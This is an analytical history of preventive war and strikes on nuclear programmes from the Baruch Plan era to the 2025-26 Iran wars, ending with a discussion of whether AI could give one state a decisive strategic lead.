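The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for opposing the First World War, wanted to enforce the Baruch Plan by threatening war. He thought that only a world government with a monopoly of major weapons could prevent nuclear war in the long run, and that the Soviet Union was the main obstacle to one. The American monopoly gave the West a few years to insist on one. In a 1947 speech he called it "highly probable" that Moscow would give way if the rest of the world threatened war over atomic control. If Moscow refused, he thought the war might be short enough to avoid complete ruin, because only one side would have atomic bombs.

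He expected a later war to be much worse for Europe. According to the newspaper report *Europe's Fate in New War*, he told an audience in Amsterdam in October 1947 that once Russia had a store of bombs, war would bring Russian troops to the western edge of the Continent and American troops to Britain. America would then bomb the Continent and Russia would bomb Britain.

Hayhurst (1991) counts at least twelve occasions between 1945 and 1949 on which Russell proposed pressing Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan. Scholars still dispute whether this amounted to advocating preventive war. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes between calling for an immediate attack, backing an ultimatum one expects to succeed, and backing an ultimatum one expects to end in war. On his reading, Russell never called for an immediate attack, and until 1947 he publicly backed an ultimatum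 he thought would work. By May 1948, after the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia, he was less hopeful. He wrote privately to Walter Marseille, an American correspondent, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war." In the same letter he accepted that the Red Army might overrun western Europe first, but still thought the war would be worth it.

Blitz (2002), in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, rejects the term "preventive war". He describes Russell's position as a conditional threat meant to avoid war, and points out that Russell had never been an absolute pacifist. Albert Einstein, who also wanted a world government, would have invited the Russians to join and gone ahead without them if they refused.

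Russell made the dispute worse by giving conflicting accounts of his views. In November 1948 he told pupils at Westminster School that if Soviet policy did not change, the choices were war before Russia had the bomb, war afterwards, or submission. Newspapers reported this as a call for war, and he denied it. In 1953 he called the story a communist invention, but in 1959 he told a BBC interviewer that it was "entirely true". His audience in 1950 had taken him to mean war. Andrew Bone records that the Cambridge University Labour Club, of which Russell was president, voted 28 to 8 to condemn his statements on preventive war.

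Perkins and Blitz rightly distinguish an ultimatum from a surprise attack, but the difference is smaller than it looks. Russell said in 1959 that nobody can threaten unless he is prepared to have his bluff called. A government that followed his advice would have had to fight if Moscow refused, and Stalin had already refused the Baruch Plan. The ultimatum would also have given the Red Army time to prepare.

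John von Neumann, a mathematician who had helped to design the plutonium bomb and to found game theory, is said to have favored attacking the Soviet Union without an ultimatum. *Life* magazine's 1957 obituary reported that he said around 1950, "If you say today at five o'clock, I say why not one o'clock?" He left no full written statement of the argument, so historians rely on recollections like this one, but he told a Senate committee in 1955 that he was much more militaristic than most people.

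The logic of the remark is that if war is certain and the enemy is gaining strength, each day of delay makes victory harder. This depends on war being certain, because if there is a fair chance that it will never come, attacking early means accepting a disaster that waiting might have avoided. Von Neumann was right that the Soviet Union would soon have many bombs, but the war he expected did not happen.

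### The debate inside the government

Some American officials made similar arguments. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) quotes a December 1947 report by the board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini. The board argued that Americans must revise their "traditional attitudes" about aggression, because attacking first would be the only generally effective defence. It wanted Congress to make it the president's duty, after consulting the cabinet, to order an atomic strike to forestall one on the United States. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, sent the report to the White House and marked these paragraphs for Truman's attention, but Congress passed no such law.

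Much of what Gentile calls preventive war here is closer to pre-emption, because the board had in mind an enemy preparing to strike. The war plans of the period don't prove that the Pentagon meant to start a war, since planners have to work out how to fight one whether or not they want it. Perkins claims that the Defense Department advocated preventive war from 1946 to 1950 through plans such as Broiler, but Gentile writes that preventive war never became official policy.

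*NSC 68*, a National Security Council review written after the Soviet test by a group led by Paul Nitze of the State Department, directly considered going to war. It called "powerful" the argument that democracies might be unable to mobilise against Soviet expansion unless they were actually fighting. It still rejected war. It judged that atomic bombing alone would not make Moscow surrender, and that the Red Army could still take most or all of Eurasia. Western Europe might never recover from the long war that followed. A surprise attack would also be "morally corrosive" at home and would turn allies away, so even after a victory the world would be hard to put in order. But *NSC 68* did allow for pre-emption, saying the United States should try to strike if a Soviet attack was on its way or about to come.

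The Korean War began in June 1950, and that summer two officials publicly departed from official policy. On 25 August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, told an audience in Boston that the United States should be willing to go as far as "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The State Department disowned the speech. Days later General Orvil Anderson, commandant of the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites within a week if ordered to. The air force chief, Hoyt Vandenberg, removed him from his post.

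The strategist Bernard Brodie later wrote that preventive war had been a "live issue" only for "a very small but earnest minority". The historian Marc Trachtenberg thinks this kind of thinking was more common among officials than people later remembered. Both could be right, because an official might think the Soviet position would improve with time without being ready to recommend an attack.

President Eisenhower considered the idea privately in a memorandum to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, on 8 September 1953, a month after the Soviet Union had tested its first thermonuclear device. He feared that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States either into war or into some form of dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, Americans might have to ask whether their duty to future generations required them to "initiate war at the most propitious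 moment". This is the cost motive that Powell describes, but Eisenhower only raised the question and did not order any preparations.

In the spring of 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that the United States consider deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet hydrogen bomb became a serious threat. The army's chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, condemned this as contrary to the country's founding principles. In August Eisenhower told reporters that preventive war was "an impossibility today".

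That December the National Security Council (1954) considered a draft policy that put the rejection in writing. It ruled out preventive war, and any action meant to provoke the other side into war, for the United States and its allies. It did so even though it predicted that the Soviet Union would be able to strike a crippling blow at the United States within about five years. According to the draft, only an agreement or large-scale military action could stop the growth of Soviet nuclear forces, and neither the United States nor its major allies could accept starting such action. The final version of January 1955 kept the rejection.

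### Why the United States held back

The shortage of bombs is a good explanation for American restraint in the first years. In May 1949 a committee under General Hubert Harmon reported on a planned attack on seventy Soviet cities. By Gentile's account, the committee expected the attack to destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but not to break the population's will, and thought it might even unite Soviet citizens behind their government. The United States had also cut its forces from about 12 million men in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, which left it with only a small army. But the shortage of bombs cannot explain restraint in 1954, when the United States had 1,703 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union perhaps 150.

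The Red Army explains more of that period. American planners thought that Soviet troops could easily overrun much of western Europe, and *NSC 68* shows that this still worried officials in 1950, when the American stockpile had reached about 300 bombs. By 1954 the Soviet Union could use nuclear weapons too, and the National Security Council believed that the Soviets could already devastate major American allies and seriously damage the United States. War would therefore have brought heavy losses throughout the period, at first because the United States had too few bombs to win quickly, even while the Soviet Union had none, and later because the Soviet Union could strike back even though the United States had plenty.

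The models from the start of this account can be used to estimate how much damage war had to threaten to deter an American attack. Suppose that American leaders expected their chance of winning to fall from 0.8 to 0.5. With δ at 0.9, Fearon's version predicts an attack unless war would do the United States damage worth at least 0.7 of the whole prize in every later period. In Powell's version, where the declining state makes the offers, very patient leaders would keep the peace if war destroyed about 23 per cent of the prize or more. The loss of western Europe could easily have been that large. The numbers are invented, but with them Powell's version can explain American restraint without assuming moral scruples or a mistake.

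Moral objections probably mattered as well. Truman wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns that Truman was reading later ideas about deterrence back into the 1940s, and a president has reasons to look principled in his memoirs. The secret papers are better evidence because their writers had less to gain from looking principled. Ridgway's protest and the moral passages in *NSC 68* suggest that officials had moral objections. They objected more to striking first than to the bomb itself, since the same government had bombed Hiroshima and was planning to bomb dozens of Soviet cities if war came.

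These scruples are hard to separate from the need for allies. An early war plan relied on bases in Britain, Egypt and India, and allied governments could have refused to let bombers use them for an unprovoked attack. Dulles (1953) recorded that Winston Churchill and Anthony Eden warned the Americans in December 1953 that an instant atomic response to a local attack might be morally repellent to most of the world. A surprise attack in peacetime would have been far harder to justify.

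Wrong estimates also made waiting easier. In 1948, officials who expected a Soviet bomb in 1953 had no reason yet to choose between going to war and losing the monopoly. Matthews and Anderson publicly called for war within a year of the news that the estimate was wrong, which fits this explanation. But Truman knew from September 1949 that it was wrong and still did not attack, so the mistake may have delayed the choice but does not explain its outcome.

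The last explanation is that American leaders thought they could keep some kind of lead. Truman reportedly told the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer that the Soviet Union would never have a bomb. After the monopoly ended in 1949, officials could still believe in permanent superiority. In January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead. *NSC 68* put American output in 1949 at 255 billion dollars and Soviet output at about 65 billion, and recommended a rapid build-up instead of war. Britain had made a similar choice before 1914, when it relied on its shipyards to keep its lead over Germany. By 1954 this confidence had weakened, and the National Security Council expected mutual deterrence, in which neither side would dare to start a general war.

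The documents best support the explanation that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union because of the harm a war would do, above all the likely loss of western Europe. We cannot tell from them what Truman would have done if he had had 1,700 bombs and there had been no Soviet troops in Germany.

### What the monopoly gained in bargaining

The United States got much less from its monopoly than it had hoped. In September 1945 Secretary of State James Byrnes went to a conference in London expecting the bomb to make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket and conceded almost nothing. Over the next four years Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan, tightened its control of eastern Europe and backed the communist takeover in Prague.

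Moscow also blockaded West Berlin from June 1948. Truman sent about 60 B-29s to Britain that summer. None of them could deliver atomic bombs, though newspapers assumed that they could. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949, mainly because the Western airlift had kept the city supplied. The bomb may have helped dissuade him from shooting at the transport planes, but there is no direct evidence of that.

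The monopoly's clearest benefit may have been protecting western Europe. The National Security Council wrote in 1950 that American atomic superiority inhibited Soviet aggression, and the monopoly let the United States send most of its soldiers home while still promising to defend its allies. It is uncertain how much the monopoly deterred Stalin, because he may never have meant to invade. American studies written at the time also predicted that he would avoid a major war for several years.

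The results were poor partly because Washington did not try very hard. *NSC 68* admitted that the United States was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to force agreements on Moscow. Such a threat would have been hard to believe in any case. Stalin could doubt that Americans would destroy Soviet cities over an election in Poland, and his army in Germany could attack western Europe in retaliation if they did. The bomb helped to force terms on Japan, which had lost its navy and could not hit back, but against the Soviet Union it was good for little more than defence.

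## Attacks on nuclear programmes, 1963 to 2026

By the 1960s an American attack on the Soviet Union would have put American cities at risk, but China had no nuclear weapons and could not reach the United States. An attack on China's programme therefore looked much less dangerous than the war Truman and Eisenhower had rejected, and American officials considered one for almost two years. Governments have since planned or carried out attacks on nuclear sites in at least eight other countries.

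### China, 1963 to 1969

President Kennedy worried about a Chinese bomb more than many of his officials did. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the director of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would upset world politics so badly that "it would be intolerable". *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified records to trace what the government did next.

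In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to pressure China, from propaganda and blockade to sabotage, conventional bombing and a tactical nuclear weapon. In his covering note, General Curtis LeMay called open force "unrealistic", partly because China could sign a test ban under pressure and then break it. He also warned of retaliation, but thought Soviet cooperation could make the difference between a wider war and a quick Chinese retreat.

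In July Kennedy therefore told Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate a test ban, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev would not discuss either option. Although he was quarrelling with China, he could hardly conspire with the United States against a fellow communist state. He also told Harriman that nuclear weapons would make China more restrained.

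In September Kennedy discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly to the nuclear plant at Baotou without being shot down. In December, after Kennedy's death, the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing. The bombing would have required a great many flights, which is probably why they also proposed studying a nuclear attack.

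Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, made the case against attacking China's nuclear programme. He argued in 1963 that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could destroy China and China could not strike back. In April 1964 he estimated that bombing would delay the programme by perhaps four or five years. He thought China would probably rebuild underground and might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. He also warned that the United States might not know where all the targets were.

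He was right about the targets. American analysts assumed that China would make its bomb from plutonium, and they mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. But China's first bomb used enriched uranium from Lanzhou, where production had begun by mid-January 1964. According to Johnson's own study, the Lanzhou plant might be impossible to complete. A successful raid on Baotou that spring might not have stopped the test.

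On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided that a Chinese test was better than an unprovoked American attack. Johnson agreed and also approved another approach to Moscow. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador told Bundy that Chinese nuclear weapons had "no importance" against either of their countries. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

Bundy later dismissed the whole discussion as talk, which is hard to reconcile with the bombing plan and the approaches to Moscow. The two presidents differed mainly in how much they thought a Chinese bomb would change. In Fearon's terms, Kennedy expected a large fall in American power and Robert Johnson a small one. Rachel Whitlark's *All Options on the Table* (2021) argues more generally that leaders' existing beliefs about nuclear weapons determine whether they consider force. But Lyndon Johnson was also running as the peace candidate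 in the November election, and Kennedy never saw the State Department's studies. China stayed cautious after its test, so Kennedy's fear looks exaggerated.

Five years later, Moscow raised the subject. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969. On 18 August a Soviet diplomat in Washington, Boris Davydov, asked a State Department official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear sites. American officials responded by publicly warning against a wider war. China agreed to border talks that autumn, and the Soviet Union did not attack.

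By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb and probably had a few dozen weapons. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts 1969 as a case in which a government seriously considered attacking a nuclear-armed state. Burr and Richelson leave open whether Moscow intended to attack. The question asked at the lunch in Washington does not settle this, because a government that only wanted to frighten China into negotiating would have asked it too.

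### Osirak and what Iraq did next

In the 1970s Iraq bought a research reactor, known as Osirak, from France. It was open to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks whether countries divert nuclear material to weapons. Iranian jets slightly damaged the site in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor before it started up, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built "three, four, five bombs".

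Iraq still had no nuclear bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, so many people credit Israel's 1981 raid with stopping it from building one. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the war that followed the invasion, thanked the man who led the Israeli air force at the time of the raid for making his job easier.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) uses Iraqi sources to dispute this. In her account, Iraq was drifting towards a nuclear weapons option before the raid but had no organised weapons programme. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs, and inspectors or French engineers would probably have noticed an attempt to use it that way. After the raid, Saddam started a secret programme based on enriched uranium, with no foreign engineers to watch it. By one widely repeated estimate, its staff grew from about 400 to about 7,000. A decade later,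 despite much waste, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

Braut-Hegghammer calls the raid's effect mixed, because it also pushed Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Nobody can know what Saddam would have done with an intact reactor, and he might have ordered a secret programme anyway, since he was fighting a long war with Iran and had shown interest in nuclear weapons in the 1970s. But her evidence shows that the raid did not end Iraq's effort. By 1990 Iraq had a much larger programme, and outsiders could not watch it as they could the reactor Israel destroyed.

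Iraq's defeat in 1991 and the inspections that followed ended that programme. Fuhrmann notes that many American bombs missed their targets during the war, and that some plants survived because the United States did not know about them. UN inspectors found and dismantled much of what the bombers had left. In January 1993 the United States badly damaged an enrichment plant at Zaafaraniyah with cruise missiles, to punish Iraq for obstructing the inspectors.

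### North Korea in 1994 and Iraq in 2003

In 1993 inspectors found signs that North Korea had misreported its plutonium, and it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons. By June 1994 the Pentagon had a plan to bomb the nuclear complex at Yongbyon. William Perry, the defence secretary, later said that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop it".

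But North Korean artillery could hit Seoul. According to Don Oberdorfer's *The Two Koreas*, American commanders estimated that the first ninety days of a war would cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and found a way to resume talks. In October North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors.

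The freeze lasted about eight years, longer than Robert Johnson had expected bombing to delay China's nuclear programme. It collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. In 1994, American intelligence thought that North Korea might already have enough plutonium for one or two bombs, so the Clinton administration was planning an attack without being certain that it would come in time.

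In 2003 the United States went to war with Iraq, which had no nuclear programme. The Bush administration said that Iraq was rebuilding its weapons of mass destruction. On 7 March the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and the invasion began less than two weeks later. The official American survey after the war concluded that Saddam Hussein had ended the programme in 1991. Saddam told an American interrogator that he had not wanted Iran to know how weak Iraq was.

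Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro use this war to illustrate their theory in *Known Unknowns* (2014). Fearon's model treats shifts in power as given, but a government chooses whether to build a bomb. Debs and Monteiro argue that there would be no preventive war if rivals could see that choice clearly. A government would not start a project that it expected to provoke an attack, and its rivals would allow a project that was not worth a war to them. But a government that can hide its project may try to finish before anyone notices, and because its rivals know this, they may attack without proof.

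Such attacks could often be mistaken, as the figures used earlier to illustrate Fearon's model show. In that example, the declining state attacks if it thinks a project has more than about a 19 per cent chance of success. Suppose instead that the project would certainly succeed, but the declining state cannot tell whether its rival has started one. If the rival always armed, it would always be attacked. If it never armed, the declining state would have no reason to attack, so the rival could arm safely. The rival therefore arms about 19 per cent of the time, which leaves the declining state undecided about whether to attack. About 81 per cent of attacks then hit a country that is not arming. If the attacker's chance of winning rises from 0.6 to 0.9, it needs only a 7 per cent suspicion to attack, and 93 per cent of its attacks are mistaken. Debs and Monteiro reach the same general conclusion,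 that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that is not arming.

The United States expected a quick victory in 2003 and acted on weak evidence, as the theory predicts. But inspectors in Iraq were then reducing the uncertainty at little cost, and the Bush administration chose not to wait for them. Debs and Monteiro could answer that no inspection can prove that nothing is hidden. But the administration had other reasons for wanting to remove Saddam, and these may explain its impatience better than doubt about a bomb does.

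### Syria and Stuxnet

In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria was building a reactor at al-Kibar, in its eastern desert, with North Korean help. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the US air force could do it easily, but that an attack without warning or announced justification "would create severe blowback". Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 6 September, before it began operating.

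Syria denied that the site had been a reactor, bulldozed the ruins and did not retaliate. Israel said nothing officially about the strike for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria not to respond. According to Fuhrmann, few leaders condemned the attack. Nobody has found evidence that Syria tried to build another reactor before civil war broke out in 2011, so this is the best example of a strike that apparently ended a programme.

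Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at the Iranian plant at Natanz. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted responsibility. The worm made the centrifuges spin too fast or too slowly while showing their operators normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that it broke about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009.

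American officials told the journalist David Sanger that sabotage such as the Stuxnet worm had set Iran back by eighteen months to two years. But Iran's total output of enriched uranium kept rising in 2010. Ivanka Barzashka argued in 2013 that the worm had done little harm and may have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses in the plant. Even so, Stuxnet damaged a nuclear programme without killing anyone or starting a war, and no air raid could be guaranteed to do that.

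### Iran in 2025 and 2026

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its enrichment in return for sanctions relief. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, and Iran gradually exceeded the limits. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz, and Iran blamed Israel. Two days later it announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent, much closer to the 90 per cent typical of weapons. The timing suggests that the sabotage hastened this step, though Iran may already have wanted to take it.

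Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025. On 22 June the United States joined in, dropping its largest conventional bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and firing cruise missiles at Isfahan. A ceasefire followed two days later. CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile* reports that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the attack began, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Iran was the only country without nuclear weapons that enriched uranium to this level. But the IAEA had said before the war it had "no indication" of a systematic programme to build a weapon.

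Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, and in July the Pentagon put it at up to two years. Mediafax's *Mister în jurul unei instalații nucleare din Iran*, relaying Reuters, reports that the campaign destroyed or badly damaged all the enrichment plants known to inspectors, except for one that Iran had declared only on 12 June. Inspectors had planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day, and they still do not know exactly where it is. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, told a French radio station that November that the strikes had "considerably" delayed Iran's ability to make a weapon. He added that a country with enough knowledge could rebuild.

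The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that they hit nuclear sites again. Trump insisted that the purpose was to stop Iran from building a bomb. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a quarter of the world's oil trade, and struck targets in the Gulf states, including data centres. The heaviest fighting ended in April.

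In June the two governments negotiated a memorandum. Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would suspend sanctions, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Grossi said in Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026) that his inspectors would return. But the truce broke down on 8 July, as Turse reported in *Another Trump Ceasefire With Iran Crumbles* (2026). According to *US waiting for Iran’s next move on ending war*, from the Russian state news agency TASS, the United States said it resumed large-scale strikes because Iran had broken the terms on the strait.

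The United States then relied mainly on a naval blockade. In early December, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*, Trump said that new Israeli strikes would "make sense" and that he no longer needed a deal. Iran refused to reopen the strait until the United States met seven conditions.

The inspectors can say little about what the two wars achieved. Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that remote monitoring had found no sign of repairs at the bombed sites, according to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*. But The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* describes a November report in which the IAEA could not verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kilograms, or of another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium. Its inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily before June 2025, but now have access only to the Bushehr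 power station.

The strikes destroyed much of Iran's equipment, but they also left outsiders knowing much less about its programme. Iran probably can't enrich uranium on its earlier scale, though a small hidden plant could enrich its existing stock enough for bombs. In Debs and Monteiro's theory, such uncertainty makes further attacks more likely, whether or not Iran is building a weapon. Iran also now has a stronger reason to want one, as Iraq did after the 1981 strike.

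### Which programmes states attack

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) tested what predicts an attack. They collected every case from 1941 to 2000 in which one country struck another's nuclear sites or seriously considered doing so, and compared these with cases in which neither happened. An attack was more likely if the two countries had fought each other before, if their foreign policies diverged, and if the country with the programme was highly autocratic.

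A later team reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code and got the same result for earlier violent conflict, a coefficient of 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. If this is on the usual log-odds scale for yes-or-no outcomes, earlier fighting multiplies the odds by about 17, but the data are compatible with anything from about 2 to 120. Past violence therefore seems to matter, but there are too few cases to tell how much.

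Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter states from attacking. This is difficult to reconcile with individual cases, since Fuhrmann himself writes that the United States did not attack China or North Korea partly because it expected the military consequences to be too severe, and that India did not attack Pakistan partly because it feared condemnation. The discrepancy may arise partly because the study counts serious plans as well as attacks. A strong fear of a rival's bomb could lead a government to draw up plans, and the expected consequences could then determine whether it carried them out.

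The effect of autocracy is also uncertain. Every non-nuclear state whose nuclear programme has been attacked was undemocratic, while three democracies, Britain, France and India, built bombs without being attacked. Fuhrmann thinks autocracies look more dangerous because little restrains their leaders. But Britain and France were allies of the United States, the country best able to attack them, and this may have protected them more than being democracies did.

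The usual target has been a hostile, weaker state without a bomb, often with only one or two important sites. The attacks on Osirak and al-Kibar fit this pattern best. Those on Iran in 2025 did not, because its programme was large and dispersed. Years earlier, Fuhrmann had listed six sites that an attacker would probably have to destroy and warned that Iran might close the Strait of Hormuz. But in 2024 Israel had badly damaged Iran's air defences and its Lebanese ally Hezbollah, which made an attack look less dangerous. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is the other large exception, because Iraq had no programme to destroy.

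### Whether attacks delay a bomb

In a 2011 companion study, Kreps and Fuhrmann concluded that force had sometimes delayed a bomb but was not a reliable way to prevent one. The cases since then are consistent with this. In Fearon's model, if the rival can rebuild, a delay of T years is worth only a share 1 − δᵀ of the value of stopping the project for good, where δ is the yearly discount factor. With δ = 0.9, a two-year delay is worth 19 per cent as much and a five-year delay 41 per cent. An attacker can gain more by striking again, but each new attack has its own drawbacks, and the target learns to hide or bury its plants.

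A simple comparison of outcomes makes attacks look more effective than this. The table lists cases from Fuhrmann's survey in which a government considered attacking a nuclear programme but did not do so.

| Date | Government that considered an attack | Target | What became of the target's programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963–64 | United States | China | first test in 1964 |
| 1967 | Egypt | Israel | probably had its first weapons that year |
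| 1970s | Soviet Union | South Africa | built six bombs, then dismantled them |
| 1982–87 | India | Pakistan | tests in 1998 |
| 1984 | Pakistan | India | had tested a device in 1974, more tests in 1998 |
| 1991 and 1994 | South Korea, then the United States | North Korea | first test in 2006 |

All six targets acquired nuclear weapons. Attacks hit the nuclear programmes of four countries that had no nuclear weapons: Germany, Iraq, Syria and Iran. None of the four is known to have built one.

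Governments tend to strike where they expect to succeed and to escape heavy retaliation. China's size and North Korea's artillery discouraged attackers and gave both countries more time to finish their work. Iraq and Syria each had one main plant and were far from a bomb when Israel struck. Other events also hurt the countries that were attacked. Germany lost the Second World War, Iraq lost a war and had to admit inspectors, and Syria fell into civil war. A government could therefore learn little from success at Osirak or al-Kibar about its chances against a large, dispersed programme.

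The list of near-attacks is also incomplete. Historians know much about American plans because the United States declassifies its papers, but other governments may have considered attacks that nobody has discovered. Some countries may never have started a programme because they expected an attack. Debs and Monteiro argue in *Nuclear Politics* (2017) that countries much weaker than their enemies seldom get the bomb without a powerful protector. If so, the threat of force prevents some programmes that never appear in the statistics, so counting air raids understates its effect.

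### Rivals that already have nuclear weapons

No government is known to have made a serious attempt to destroy the nuclear programme of a rival that already had the bomb. The United States held back from attacking the Soviet programme before 1954, and the Soviet Union held back from attacking China's in 1969. In 1965 American navy officials, including Paul Nitze, suggested sinking China's first missile submarine on its maiden voyage, but their superiors did not take up the idea. After the raid on Osirak, Libya wanted to bomb Israel's reactor at Dimona, but Iraq and the Soviet Union showed little interest in helping.

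Iraq comes closest to an exception. During the 1991 Gulf War it fired Scud missiles at Dimona, although Israel was widely believed to have nuclear weapons. The missiles landed well away from the reactor, and Israel did not retaliate. Iraq was already at war and under heavy bombing, so it had less to lose than a government deciding whether to break a peace. Ukraine also destroyed nuclear-capable Russian bombers in a drone attack in June 2025. Russia had been using the same types of bomber to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine. It did not respond with nuclear weapons.

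Both attacks show that a nuclear arsenal does not protect every site connected with it, but neither could have disarmed the target. Fear of nuclear retaliation may explain why no state has tried a more ambitious attack. It may also be partly because an attack achieves less once the target has finished bombs, since destroying reactors and enrichment plants does not remove them. There are too few known cases to tell these explanations apart.

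In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of these sites every January since 1992, including after their conflicts in 1999 and 2025.

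## Whether AI would give one state a decisive lead, 1965 to 2026

The United States had the atomic bomb to itself for four years but could not make the Soviet Union accept its terms. Since long before today's AI existed, some writers have expected AI to give a country a much larger lead, because AI systems might improve themselves and then speed up the development of everything else.

### From Good to a new Manhattan Project

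In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual task. Since designing machines is one of those tasks, it could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote mainly about what it would mean for humanity as a whole, and said little about which country would own the machine.

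In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough for "complete world domination". He argued that whether the leading project gains one depends on how far it is ahead of the next project and how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that transition took decades, several projects would go through it at the same time. If it took days, a project three months behind would not have started it by the time the leader finished. In earlier races, such as those for the atomic bomb and the satellite, the second country was usually no more than a few years behind. A lead of ordinary size could therefore be decisive, but only if the transition were unusually fast.

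Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to the United States and China in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. If AI improved fast enough, he thought, a lead of months might be enough.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, as Rendall and colleagues recount. The comparison may fit in a way the commission did not intend, because the Allies built the atomic bomb to beat a German project that had almost stopped. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government but does not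 guide China's AI developers the way it guides Silicon Valley. Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), an Italian article about the CNAS report, adds that China's latest five-year plan mentions only exploring paths towards AGI.

An AI lead could turn into dominance by three main routes: faster economic growth, new weapons, and the defeat of other countries' nuclear forces.

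### Faster economic growth

A state could become dominant without attacking anyone if its economy grew much faster than all the others. Suppose a state starts with a quarter of world output, roughly the American share today, and AI lets its economy grow by 30 per cent a year while the rest of the world grows by 3 per cent. The ratio of its output to everyone else's starts at 1 to 3 and rises each year by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26. The state has half of world output after 4.7 years but needs more than 24 years to reach 99 per cent. The table also shows what happens if other countries share in the faster growth.

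| Growth in the rest of the world | Years to 50% of world output | Years to 90% | Years to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 4.7 | 14.2 | 24.5 |
| 10% a year | 6.6 | 19.7 | 34.1 |
| 20% a year | 13.7 | 41.2 | 71.1 |

The leader's advantage also stops growing once its rivals match its growth rate. If they did so after two years, the leader would keep about 35 per cent of world output. It would be richer relative to the others than before, but hardly dominant. No large economy has ever sustained growth of 30 per cent a year, and most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

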